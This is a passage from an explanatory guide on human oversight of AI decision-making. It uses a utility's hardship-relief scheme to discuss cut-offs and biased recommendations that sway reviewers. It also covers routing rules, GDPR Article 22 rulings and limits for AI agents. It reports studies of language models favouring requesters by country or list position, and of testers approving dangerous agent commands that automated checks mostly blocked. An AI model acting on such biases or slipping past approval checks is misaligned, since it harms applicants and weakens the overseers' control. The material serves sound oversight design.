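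Accuracy, the usual measure of success, also contains a value judgement, because it counts wrong refusals and wrong grants equally. Suppose the AI makes 600 wrong refusals and 400 wrong grants with a cut-off of 1/2, and lowering the cut-off to 1/4 would turn 900 refusals into grants. If 300 of those 900 households qualify, wrong refusals fall to 300 and wrong grants rise to 1,000. Total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,300, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. But if each wrong refusal counts three times as much as a wrong grant, the weighted total falls from 2,200 (400 + 3 × 600) to 1,900 (1,000 + 3 × 300). A manager who judged the system by accuracy would reject the change without having decided that the two errors matter equally.

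The formula assumes that the probabilities are right, meaning that about a quarter of households with a score of 25% qualify. If the model underestimates shift workers' chances of qualifying, a uniform cut-off is stricter for them than for everybody else. The formula also assumes that every wrong refusal does the same harm, which is doubtful when one household has a newborn baby and another doesn't. The company could set a lower cut-off for households at particular risk or let reviewers make exceptions. If the budget covers only 5,000 grants a month, that limit determines the cut-off, and the most important value judgement is the size of the budget.

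### Values in language models

A language model that reads an application and writes "recommend refusal" may have no cut-off that anybody can inspect. Its values come from its training and from the deployer's instructions. The model first learns from a vast collection of text, including its writers' assumptions. The provider then trains the model further to give the kinds of answer the provider prefers, a stage that developers often call alignment. The deployer's instructions may still leave value judgements open. If the utility writes "support customers in genuine hardship, but be alert to fraud", it hasn't specified how strong a suspicion of fraud should outweigh a given level of need, so the model's training largely determines the answer.

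These leanings can be consistent. *BiasLab* (2026), which tests models on workplace and personnel questions, found steady preferences on subjects such as remote work, employment gaps and the length of the working week. The models often rejected one side more strongly than they endorsed the other. They also uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, so *BiasLab* warns organisations not to rely on a language model's assessment when deciding whether to adopt it.

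In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) directly tested decisions about who gets what, rather than opinions on personnel policy. They told five language models to act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from a richer "Global North" country and one from a "Global South" country. They used every pairing of 32 northern and 80 southern countries and presented each pair in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

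| Model | Share of choices favouring the Global South requester |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models mostly responded to national income. They nearly always chose requesters from Ethiopia or Rwanda, and chose those from Qatar much less often. The two small models favoured the Global North regardless of income. The researchers suggest that alignment training or the geographical skew of the training text might explain this difference, but the models differ in size, training and data, so the study can't separate these causes. Some of the models are no longer current, and newer versions might behave differently. This is a concern because a deployer that replaces one model with another may change who gets help without changing its policy.

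In the study's pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved all of them, whatever the requester's country. The preferences appeared only when the model had to choose between requests. A utility that tests its AI on single applications could therefore see no problem until winter, when the budget runs short and the system has to rank people. Applicants are also affected by their position in the list, though preferring whoever comes first is hardly a value. For paywalled articles, Llama chose the southern requester in 6.5–13.9% of cases when that person came second, and in 71.1–86.5% when they came first.

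The cut-off formula can help to show how a language model weighs wrong refusals against wrong grants. If the cut-off is *t*, rearranging the formula gives C_refuse / C_grant = (1 − *t*) / *t*. The utility can take old applications that it has carefully checked, group them by how often similar households qualify, and find the rate at which the model starts to recommend relief. If that rate is 40%, the model is behaving as if a wrong refusal were 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as bad as a wrong grant. If the utility intended a ratio of three, it needs to change the instructions and test again.

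### Whether reviewers supply the missing values

If an organisation leaves these choices rough, its reviewers may not correct them. In the hospital programme, the system gave doctors background information on patients above the 55th percentile and prompted them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that drawing patients at random from each score band, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have produced 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have produced 26.9%. The simulation leaves out administrative factors that also affected enrolment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement. Still, if human review had been correcting the choice of outcome, the actual figure should have been further from 18.3%.

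*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment on the same question by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

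About a third of the professionals worked without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told both AI groups which version they had and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Building the fair version had already required a value judgement, because leaving out the two characteristics reduced the hiring model's accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%.

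Participants followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The recommendations still affected whom they chose. Professionals working without AI favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the discriminatory AI they discriminated against women instead. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either AI as without one.

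Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain this. They saw their role as representing their employer, did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. Such reviewers seem unlikely to be the source of an organisation's values, because they expect the organisation to provide them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Humanwashing*), people followed the AI much more closely. The researchers asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose three of five candidates for interview within four minutes. Two candidates were White men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similarly good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either two White men and one man of colour, or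 one White man and two men of colour. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were, and analysed 1,526 such choices.

| AI recommendations (high-status jobs) | Estimated chance of a mostly White selection |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Equal | 48.8% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75.0% |
| Always favouring White candidates | 90.4% |
| Moderately favouring the other candidates | 25.0% |
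| Always favouring the other candidates | 9.3% |

Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. When the AI always favoured the non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were still about 45 percentage points less likely to select mostly White candidates than without AI. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that unless the bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept" it.

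The study's design probably made following the AI easier than it would be at work. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, participants could take the AI's advice without choosing a weaker candidate. The candidates' similar quality also makes the result realistic in one respect, because a recruiter who picks two good White candidates and one good Black candidate has done nothing that looks wrong. The discrimination is in the pattern across hundreds of selections, which a person deciding one case at a time doesn't see.

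Participants' selections seemed about 13% less stereotyped when they took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures unconscious associations between race and status. None of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant, so the result justifies studying such exercises further but not relying on them.

How closely people followed the AI differed between the two experiments, perhaps because the European participants were professionals with preferences of their own and the applicants they assessed differed in education, income and interview scores. In both experiments, however, biased recommendations moved human decisions in the direction of the bias.

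### Human judgement as a starting point

Unaided human judgement is biased too, so leaving the AI out would not remove the problem. A 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, cited by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites research that found people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer messages from recruiters on recruitment platforms than other citizens did.

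People are also inconsistent for reasons other than prejudice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) describes the attraction effect, which researchers have found in human recruiters. Suppose one candidate has more experience and another has better qualifications. Adding a third who is slightly worse than the first in every way should change nothing, yet it makes people more likely to choose the first. Someone who does this has no stable view of how much experience is worth, so there is no settled value for an AI to learn or a review to restore. As the paper's title indicates, language models can have the same weakness.

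A person and a machine together can still be fairer than either alone. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, the recruiter could look through a list of candidates recommended by AI before searching the CV database, or skip the list and search by hand. The researchers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The AI's top recommendations alone would have given a ratio of 0.699. When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.813, and when they used it, 0.854. The ratio was highest, at 0.876, for candidates whom recruiters found themselves after looking through the AI's list.

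Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of job involved. Equal rates across a whole database are also a debatable standard when men and women train for different occupations. The recruiters did more than approve a recommendation. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and could add anyone they liked. Jobindex had also made a value judgement in advance. In 2021 it removed names and photographs from search results and stopped asking new job seekers for their gender, so that recruiters wouldn't take gender into account. The study can't show how much this contributed, but the fairest process in the comparison did not depend on reviewers' goodwill alone.

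### A procedure for setting the values

The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *TechDispatch 2/2025*, recommends involving human judgement at the design stage, during live monitoring and in later audits. For the design stage, an organisation needs to decide who sets the values, whom they consult, what they record and when they review it.

One named person with authority over both the policy and the budget should make the final choices and answer for them later. At the utility, this would be the head of customer support, not the data team or the provider. A ratio of 3:1 commits the company to paying more households that don't qualify, and a data scientist has no mandate to do that.

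Before deciding, the head of customer support should consult the reviewers, debt advice charities and households that have applied for relief, including some that the company refused. Kusner and Loftus argue that developers should build predictive systems with the people those systems are likely to affect, who are best placed to advise on difficult ethical questions. They also propose rotating panels to examine the effects. The company could ask such a panel whether it would be worse to refuse one household that qualifies or to pay two that don't, then repeat the question with three and five. Asking directly for "the cost ratio" would not produce a useful answer. People will disagree, so the company should check how many applications the disagreement affects. Ratios of 2:1 and 4:1 give cut-offs of 1/3 and 1/5. If only 80 applications a month fall between those cut-offs, the company can pick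 a figure in the middle, but if 800 do, it should continue the discussion.

The record can be short, provided that it gives reasons. The utility's might look like this:

| Choice | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Household cannot pay for adequate heating and other essentials | Arrears miss people who pay by going cold |
| Data | Income averaged over three months; disability benefits left out | One good month misrepresents shift workers; the benefits cover extra costs |
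| Fairness | Same share of qualifying households approved in each group | Need differs between groups |
| Cut-off | Now 1/2; move to 1/4 after a trial | A wrong refusal counts as three wrong grants |
| Exceptions | Reviewers may waive the new-account rule after domestic abuse | The rule was meant to stop people opening accounts just to claim |
| Default | Missing document: ask for it and pause debt collection | Silence is weak evidence that a household is coping |

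If the system uses a language model, the record should also contain the exact instructions, the model version and the results on a fixed set of borderline applications. The set should include choices between two applicants, tested in both orders. The record should include objections too, so that the next head of customer support can see, for example, whether the charity wanted a ratio of 5:1 and was overruled.

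Reviewers then need the parts that affect their work, especially a plain statement of when to override a recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest exploring how overrides could be based on factors that only people can judge, and how organisations could check overrides for bias. At the utility, a reviewer could depart from a recommendation because of something the applicant said on the phone, but not because she thinks the cut-off is too generous. In that case, she should tell the head of customer support, who can change it for everybody. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would let her see patterns across her decisions that she couldn't see in a single file.

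The company should review the record every year before the heating season, and whenever the provider changes the model, the budget changes or energy prices jump. A run of similar overrides should also prompt a review, because if reviewers make the same exception forty times in a month, the company probably needs to change the rule.

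## Choosing which decisions a person should make

Once the utility has written down its values, it has to choose which applications its six reviewers will look at. Reviewing all 10,000 leaves about four minutes for each, while reviewing only the 4,200 that the AI would refuse leaves about ten. The better choice depends on the purpose of the review, and people who call for a human in the loop often have different purposes in mind.

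### What the review is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why policymakers include a person in an automated decision. Some of these, such as preserving jobs or slowing the process, have nothing to do with accuracy. Policymakers rarely state their reason, so nobody can judge whether including the person worked. For an organisation that makes decisions about people, four reasons matter most: catching errors, exercising discretion, giving the affected person a hearing, and making the decision legitimate.

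Crootof and colleagues illustrate error-catching with Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. With no human involvement, the software flagged people, sent them questionnaires, charged those who didn't reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, and 44% is still a high error rate. But if the aim is to catch errors, reviewers should see the cases where the recommendation is likely to be wrong and they are likely to notice.

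A recommendation can also follow the rules and still be wrong for the person. A model that estimates the risk of an operation may reasonably assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, but the assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Discretion is for unusual cases like this, and the AI may be very confident about them because the rule plainly applies. If the utility's AI refuses the woman who opened her account last month after leaving a violent partner, it has applied the new-account rule correctly, and a reviewer looking for errors would find none. But if reviewers adjust every decision to the individual, applicants lose the benefit of equal treatment.

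A hearing gives people a chance to tell their side to somebody who can change the decision. Kaminski reads the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as creating "a right to an opportunity to be heard" (quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). Providing a hearing can be fairly simple. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that sets a customer's terms automatically but runs a phone line where she can ask a person to reconsider. A hearing is needed when the applicant disputes the decision, and an organisation can't identify those cases from its own files. Michigan's system failed here too, because it often sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people weren't checking.

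A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as properly made. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson connect legitimacy to role reversal. They argue, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, that anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy should also be subject to the laws they apply. Software can't meet this condition because, unlike a judge, it can't be put on trial. This argument applies to the gravest decisions however accurate the AI becomes, and it is much stronger for courts than for a utility. A utility's hardship reviewer might need relief herself one day, but that does little to help a household that she refuses and the AI would have approved.

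These reasons can conflict. A society might want a judge to pass every prison sentence even if software made fewer mistakes. But an organisation that says it reviews cases to catch errors can test whether its reviews catch them.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers using Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), an improvement called augmentation.

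Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a similar pattern, with g = 0.64 when the combination was compared with the person alone and −0.23 when it was compared with the better of the two. An organisation that only compares its staff with and without AI could therefore see a real improvement and never learn that the AI would have done better alone.

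Combinations of a person and an AI did better on both comparisons when each handled different subtasks. This fits the breast-screening trial described earlier, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The figure of −0.35 is a good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer helps, but it does not predict the effect in any particular hardship team.

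### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *f* the false override rate, the share of right recommendations that they wrongly change. Out of *N* recommendations, review corrects *N* × *e* × *c* errors and creates *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It reduces the total when

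*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Dividing both sides by *e* × *f* gives

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

The right-hand side is the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. Of the utility's 4,200 recommended refusals, 600 are wrong, so *e* is 1/7 and the catch rate has to be more than 6 times the false override rate. If the reviewers had a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5%, a ratio of 8, they would fix 240 of the 600 wrong refusals and turn 180 of the 3,600 right ones into wrong grants, leaving 60 fewer errors.

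If the same reviewers check the AI's 5,800 recommended grants, they create more errors than they correct. There are 13.5 right grants for every wrong one, so the reviewers stop 160 wrong payments but refuse 270 households that qualify. Reviewing every recommendation raises the company's errors from 1,000 to 1,050, whereas reviewing only the recommended refusals lowers them to 940.

This calculation counts both kinds of error equally, but the utility has already chosen to treat a wrong refusal as three times as serious as a wrong grant. With that weighting, the required ratio for refusals falls from 6 to 2. For grants it rises from 13.5 to 40.5, because each false override of a grant creates a wrong refusal. Reviewers who catch 40% of wrong grants would have to overturn fewer than 1% of right ones for the review to do more good than harm. The value judgement that favours reviewing refusals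 is therefore also a reason not to let reviewers routinely overturn grants.

The required ratio also rises as the AI improves. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, there are 99 right ones for every wrong one. Reviewers who correct 40% of the errors will then introduce more errors than they fix if they wrongly change more than about 0.4% of the right recommendations. Review that improved decisions with an earlier model may therefore make them worse with a more accurate one, even if the reviewers are just as careful.

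The formula leaves out wages and the value of a hearing. It also assumes that the reviewer settles every case, though she may pass a doubtful one to a colleague. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a framework for AI that reads financial documents, counts four outcomes separately: errors that reviewers correct, errors they accept, right outputs they needlessly change, and unclear cases they refer to someone else. The utility can only guess its two rates until it has these counts.

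### How rarely people are right where the AI is wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, on 3,957 questions, which ranged from checking facts to judging whether an AI had behaved deceptively. The 416 participants were recruited online, and the most common answer from three of them was used for each question. These answers scored 62.5%, and Sonnet scored 65.3%.

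People answering without help were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and wrong where Sonnet was right on 15.5%. If their answers had replaced Sonnet's, they would have corrected about 37% of its errors and spoiled about 24% of its right answers, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Because Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions, they needed a ratio of 1.9 to break even. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would still have scored 78.0%, well above Sonnet's score of about two-thirds.

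Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't produce that gain. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, this group answered only 20.6% correctly, compared with 36.7% for people without help. It did better where Sonnet was right, so its overall accuracy of 61.7% was about the same as theirs. The study wasn't designed to prove that the suggestions caused these differences, but an organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that people with suggestions corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

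An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found less to gain from involving people. It tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Confidence routing, which sends a question to people when the AI's confidence is low, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

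Confidence routing, which sends people the questions the AI is least confident about, only works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong, the question never reaches a person. On the questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Questions that are hard for the AI are also often hard for people. On a set of questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people without help scored 28.4%, so sending them all to people would have made the results worse.

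Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, model, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. Better calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time, did not reliably help. An AI that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

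Neither study closely matches the work of a hardship team. The participants were not specialists, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that AI often got wrong. A hardship reviewer has experience of the work and, more importantly, can phone the household and learn something that isn't in the file. People are most likely to correct an AI when they have information it lacks, so routing cases by whether a reviewer could find new information may be more useful than routing them by the AI's confidence.

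### Comparing routing rules

The utility could choose cases in at least six ways. The table applies the same 40% catch rate and 5% false override rate to each. The borderline refusals are the 900 households with a score between 25% and 50%, of which 300 qualify. Suppose that one refused household in ten includes somebody who relies on electrical medical equipment, and that refusals of these households are wrong as often as the rest. Suppose also that half of the wrongly refused households and a tenth of the rightly refused ones ask for a review.

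| Cases that people review | Cases a month | Minutes for each | Ratio needed | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 400 | 450 |
| Every refusal | 4,200 | 10 | 6 | 240 | 180 |
| Borderline refusals | 900 | 48 | 2 | 120 | 30 |
| Refusals with high stakes | 420 | 103 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| One refusal in 20, at random | 210 | 206 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Refusals the household disputes | 660 | 65 | 1.2 | 120 | 18 |

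Holding the two rates fixed probably understates the narrower rules, since a reviewer with 48 minutes should catch more than one with four.

Reviewing every application lets the organisation make the simplest promise to customers, but at these rates it increases the number of errors. If reviewers check every refusal instead, they can change a refusal to a grant but never the reverse, so the review leaves no household worse off. However, nobody checks the 400 wrong grants.

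Reviewing only the borderline refusals removes a net 90 errors, compared with 60 for reviewing every refusal. Only 300 of the other 3,300 refusals are wrong, and reviewers fix 120 of these but create 150 new errors. Under the 3:1 cost ratio, however, the 120 fixes count as 360 against the 150 new errors, so the clear refusals are also worth reviewing if the reviewers have time.

The company should also compare this review with lowering the cut-off to 1/4, as it plans to do after a trial. Lowering the cut-off would approve all 900 borderline households, a gain of 300 under the 3:1 ratio. Review gains 330 (3 × 120 − 30), only 30 more, and takes up the reviewers' time. Neither option helps a shift worker who gets a clearly low score because the AI has misread a payslip.

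In this example, high-stakes cases are no more likely to contain errors, but each error does more harm, which is the reason to have a person decide them. If a wrong refusal to a household with medical equipment counts as much as 12 wrong grants, the required ratio falls from 6 to 0.5. Legitimacy also matters most in these decisions. The company can use this rule only if its application form asks about medical equipment.

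A household's objection is the most useful signal in the table, because nearly half of the disputed refusals are wrong. The household may also supply a fact that was missing from the file. UK law now relies on safeguards of this kind for many fully automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But relying on objections misses the 300 wrongly refused households that never object, and illness, poor English or exhaustion may explain both their hardship and their silence.

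Random review fixes very few errors directly, but it can find errors that nobody suspected, including those where the AI's confidence was high and the household didn't dispute the result. It also produces the data that other rules for choosing cases need. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives an example from SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. Each month, states check whether payments to a random sample of households are correct. Chohlas-Wood used these records to train a model that predicts which cases contain errors, and then to simulate different ways of choosing cases for a second check before payment.

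A simulation compared three ways to choose which benefit cases a person should review. The first selected the cases with the highest predicted risk and left the reviewer to find the error. The second used an AI to flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Flags save time but can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. The third combined the two by checking flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then searching unflagged ones. In 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.), the payment error rate began at or above 6%, the level at which they will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Risk scores alone brought 25 of them below that level, flags alone 19, and the combined method 26. Where risk scores alone and the combined method both reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

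The sevenfold difference comes partly from the simulation's assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The combination stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, but nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag SNAP errors this well. The simulation also assumed that reviewers never change a correct payment to a wrong one, a false override rate of zero. The sample contained only households that receive benefits, so it could not show whether review reduces wrongful refusals. If the utility audited only its grants, it would also miss wrongful refusals, the errors it considers most serious.

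Since the rules find different errors, it makes sense for the utility to combine them. It could pay the AI's recommended grants without review, check borderline and high-stakes refusals before they go out, review any refusal on request, and audit one refusal in 20 at random. Even if no case fell into two groups, staff would have about 20 minutes for each of the 2,190 cases a month. The utility would also need to change its promise to customers, because most grants would take effect without a person acting on them.

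### AI agents that act

An AI agent plans and carries out a task itself, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. One task can involve hundreds of actions, so an organisation has to decide which actions need a person, as well as which cases do.

The most obvious safeguard, asking a person to approve every step, seems to work badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of requests to take an individual action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

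An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person approve each step as well would have helped very little. Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks safe ones. Even so, the fall during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about agents in general. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one, but by the three-hundredth routine approval is likely to approve without reading, so asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe.

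People seem more willing to challenge a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though they may often just want something different. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users tend to stop approving each action but interrupt the agent more often.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched it in real time, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, and they put more effort into reviewing the result. How closely they looked depended on the stakes. One developer approved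 every line of code that other people's systems relied on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The developers also took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The interviews show what skilled users do, but not how many errors they miss.

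Organisations can set limits based on whether an action can be undone and how much harm it would do if it were wrong, rather than have a person approve each step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one method, in which the system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require approval for payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds actions that are new or that the agent is unsure about. It also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long.

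If the utility let an agent handle relief applications from start to finish, its limits might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Harm if wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file or draft a letter | Yes | Small | Go ahead and keep a log |
| Pause debt collection for 30 days | Yes | Small | Go ahead and report daily |
| Pay relief of up to £200 | Partly | Moderate | Go ahead within a daily total |
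| Send a refusal | Only on paper | Serious | A person approves borderline and high-stakes cases |
| Change a customer's bank details | Partly | Serious | A person approves |
| Cut off the supply | No | Severe | Forbidden to the agent |

The company can reverse a refusal in March, but the family will already have spent February without heating. A single mistaken payment of £200 is minor, but 5,000 of them would cost £1 million, so the limit on payments needs a daily total as well as a maximum for each household.

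These limits depend on someone foreseeing what the agent might do. If the categories are too broad, they block safe actions, and if they are too detailed, they take a lot of work to keep up to date. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that intervening after an irreversible action may be impossible. A person therefore has to approve such actions beforehand. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, it is still an open research question how many requests a person can handle before approval becomes mechanical. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is realistic only if those requests don't arrive among hundreds of trivial ones.

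## What a reviewer needs, in law and in practice

Choosing the right cases to review achieves little if the reviewer can't do anything useful with them. She needs the competence to judge both the case and the AI's recommendation, the authority to change the result, enough time, the right information, and the freedom to disagree without suffering for it at work.

All five were missing in an example from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers formally supervised every classification and could override it. But they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. Some local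 managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Data protection law restricts automated decisions, so courts must decide when a person's involvement is real enough that a decision no longer counts as automated. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, regardless of how much a person contributes to the decision.

### When a decision still counts as automated

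TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the standard example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

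A lender could try to avoid making a decision based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee confirm each refusal. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA record, and the agency argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

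Two parts of the Court's reasoning matter for other organisations. First, the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Second, it warned that people would lose protection if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's act alone counted as a decision, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the agency as well as the lender therefore has to comply with Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

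The judgment concerned a score that passed from one organisation to another, so its application to a recommendation that stays inside one company is less clear. It also sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the rate of agreement alone would be a poor guide. Of the 4,200 refusals that the utility's AI recommends each month, 600 are wrong, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would still agree with 86% of them. Reviewers with the 40% catch rate and 5% false override rate assumed earlier would agree with 90%, and somebody who approved everything unread would agree with 100%. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate is a good reason to examine how the officers made their decisions, but it doesn't prove that they followed the recommendations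 without thinking.

Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that, as a precaution, the deployer treat the system as if it were deciding on its own and apply effective oversight. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation, but an organisation that follows it is less likely to have a court rule that its human review didn't count.

Drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands after it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that employees in its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. It found that the human role had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge those employees had.

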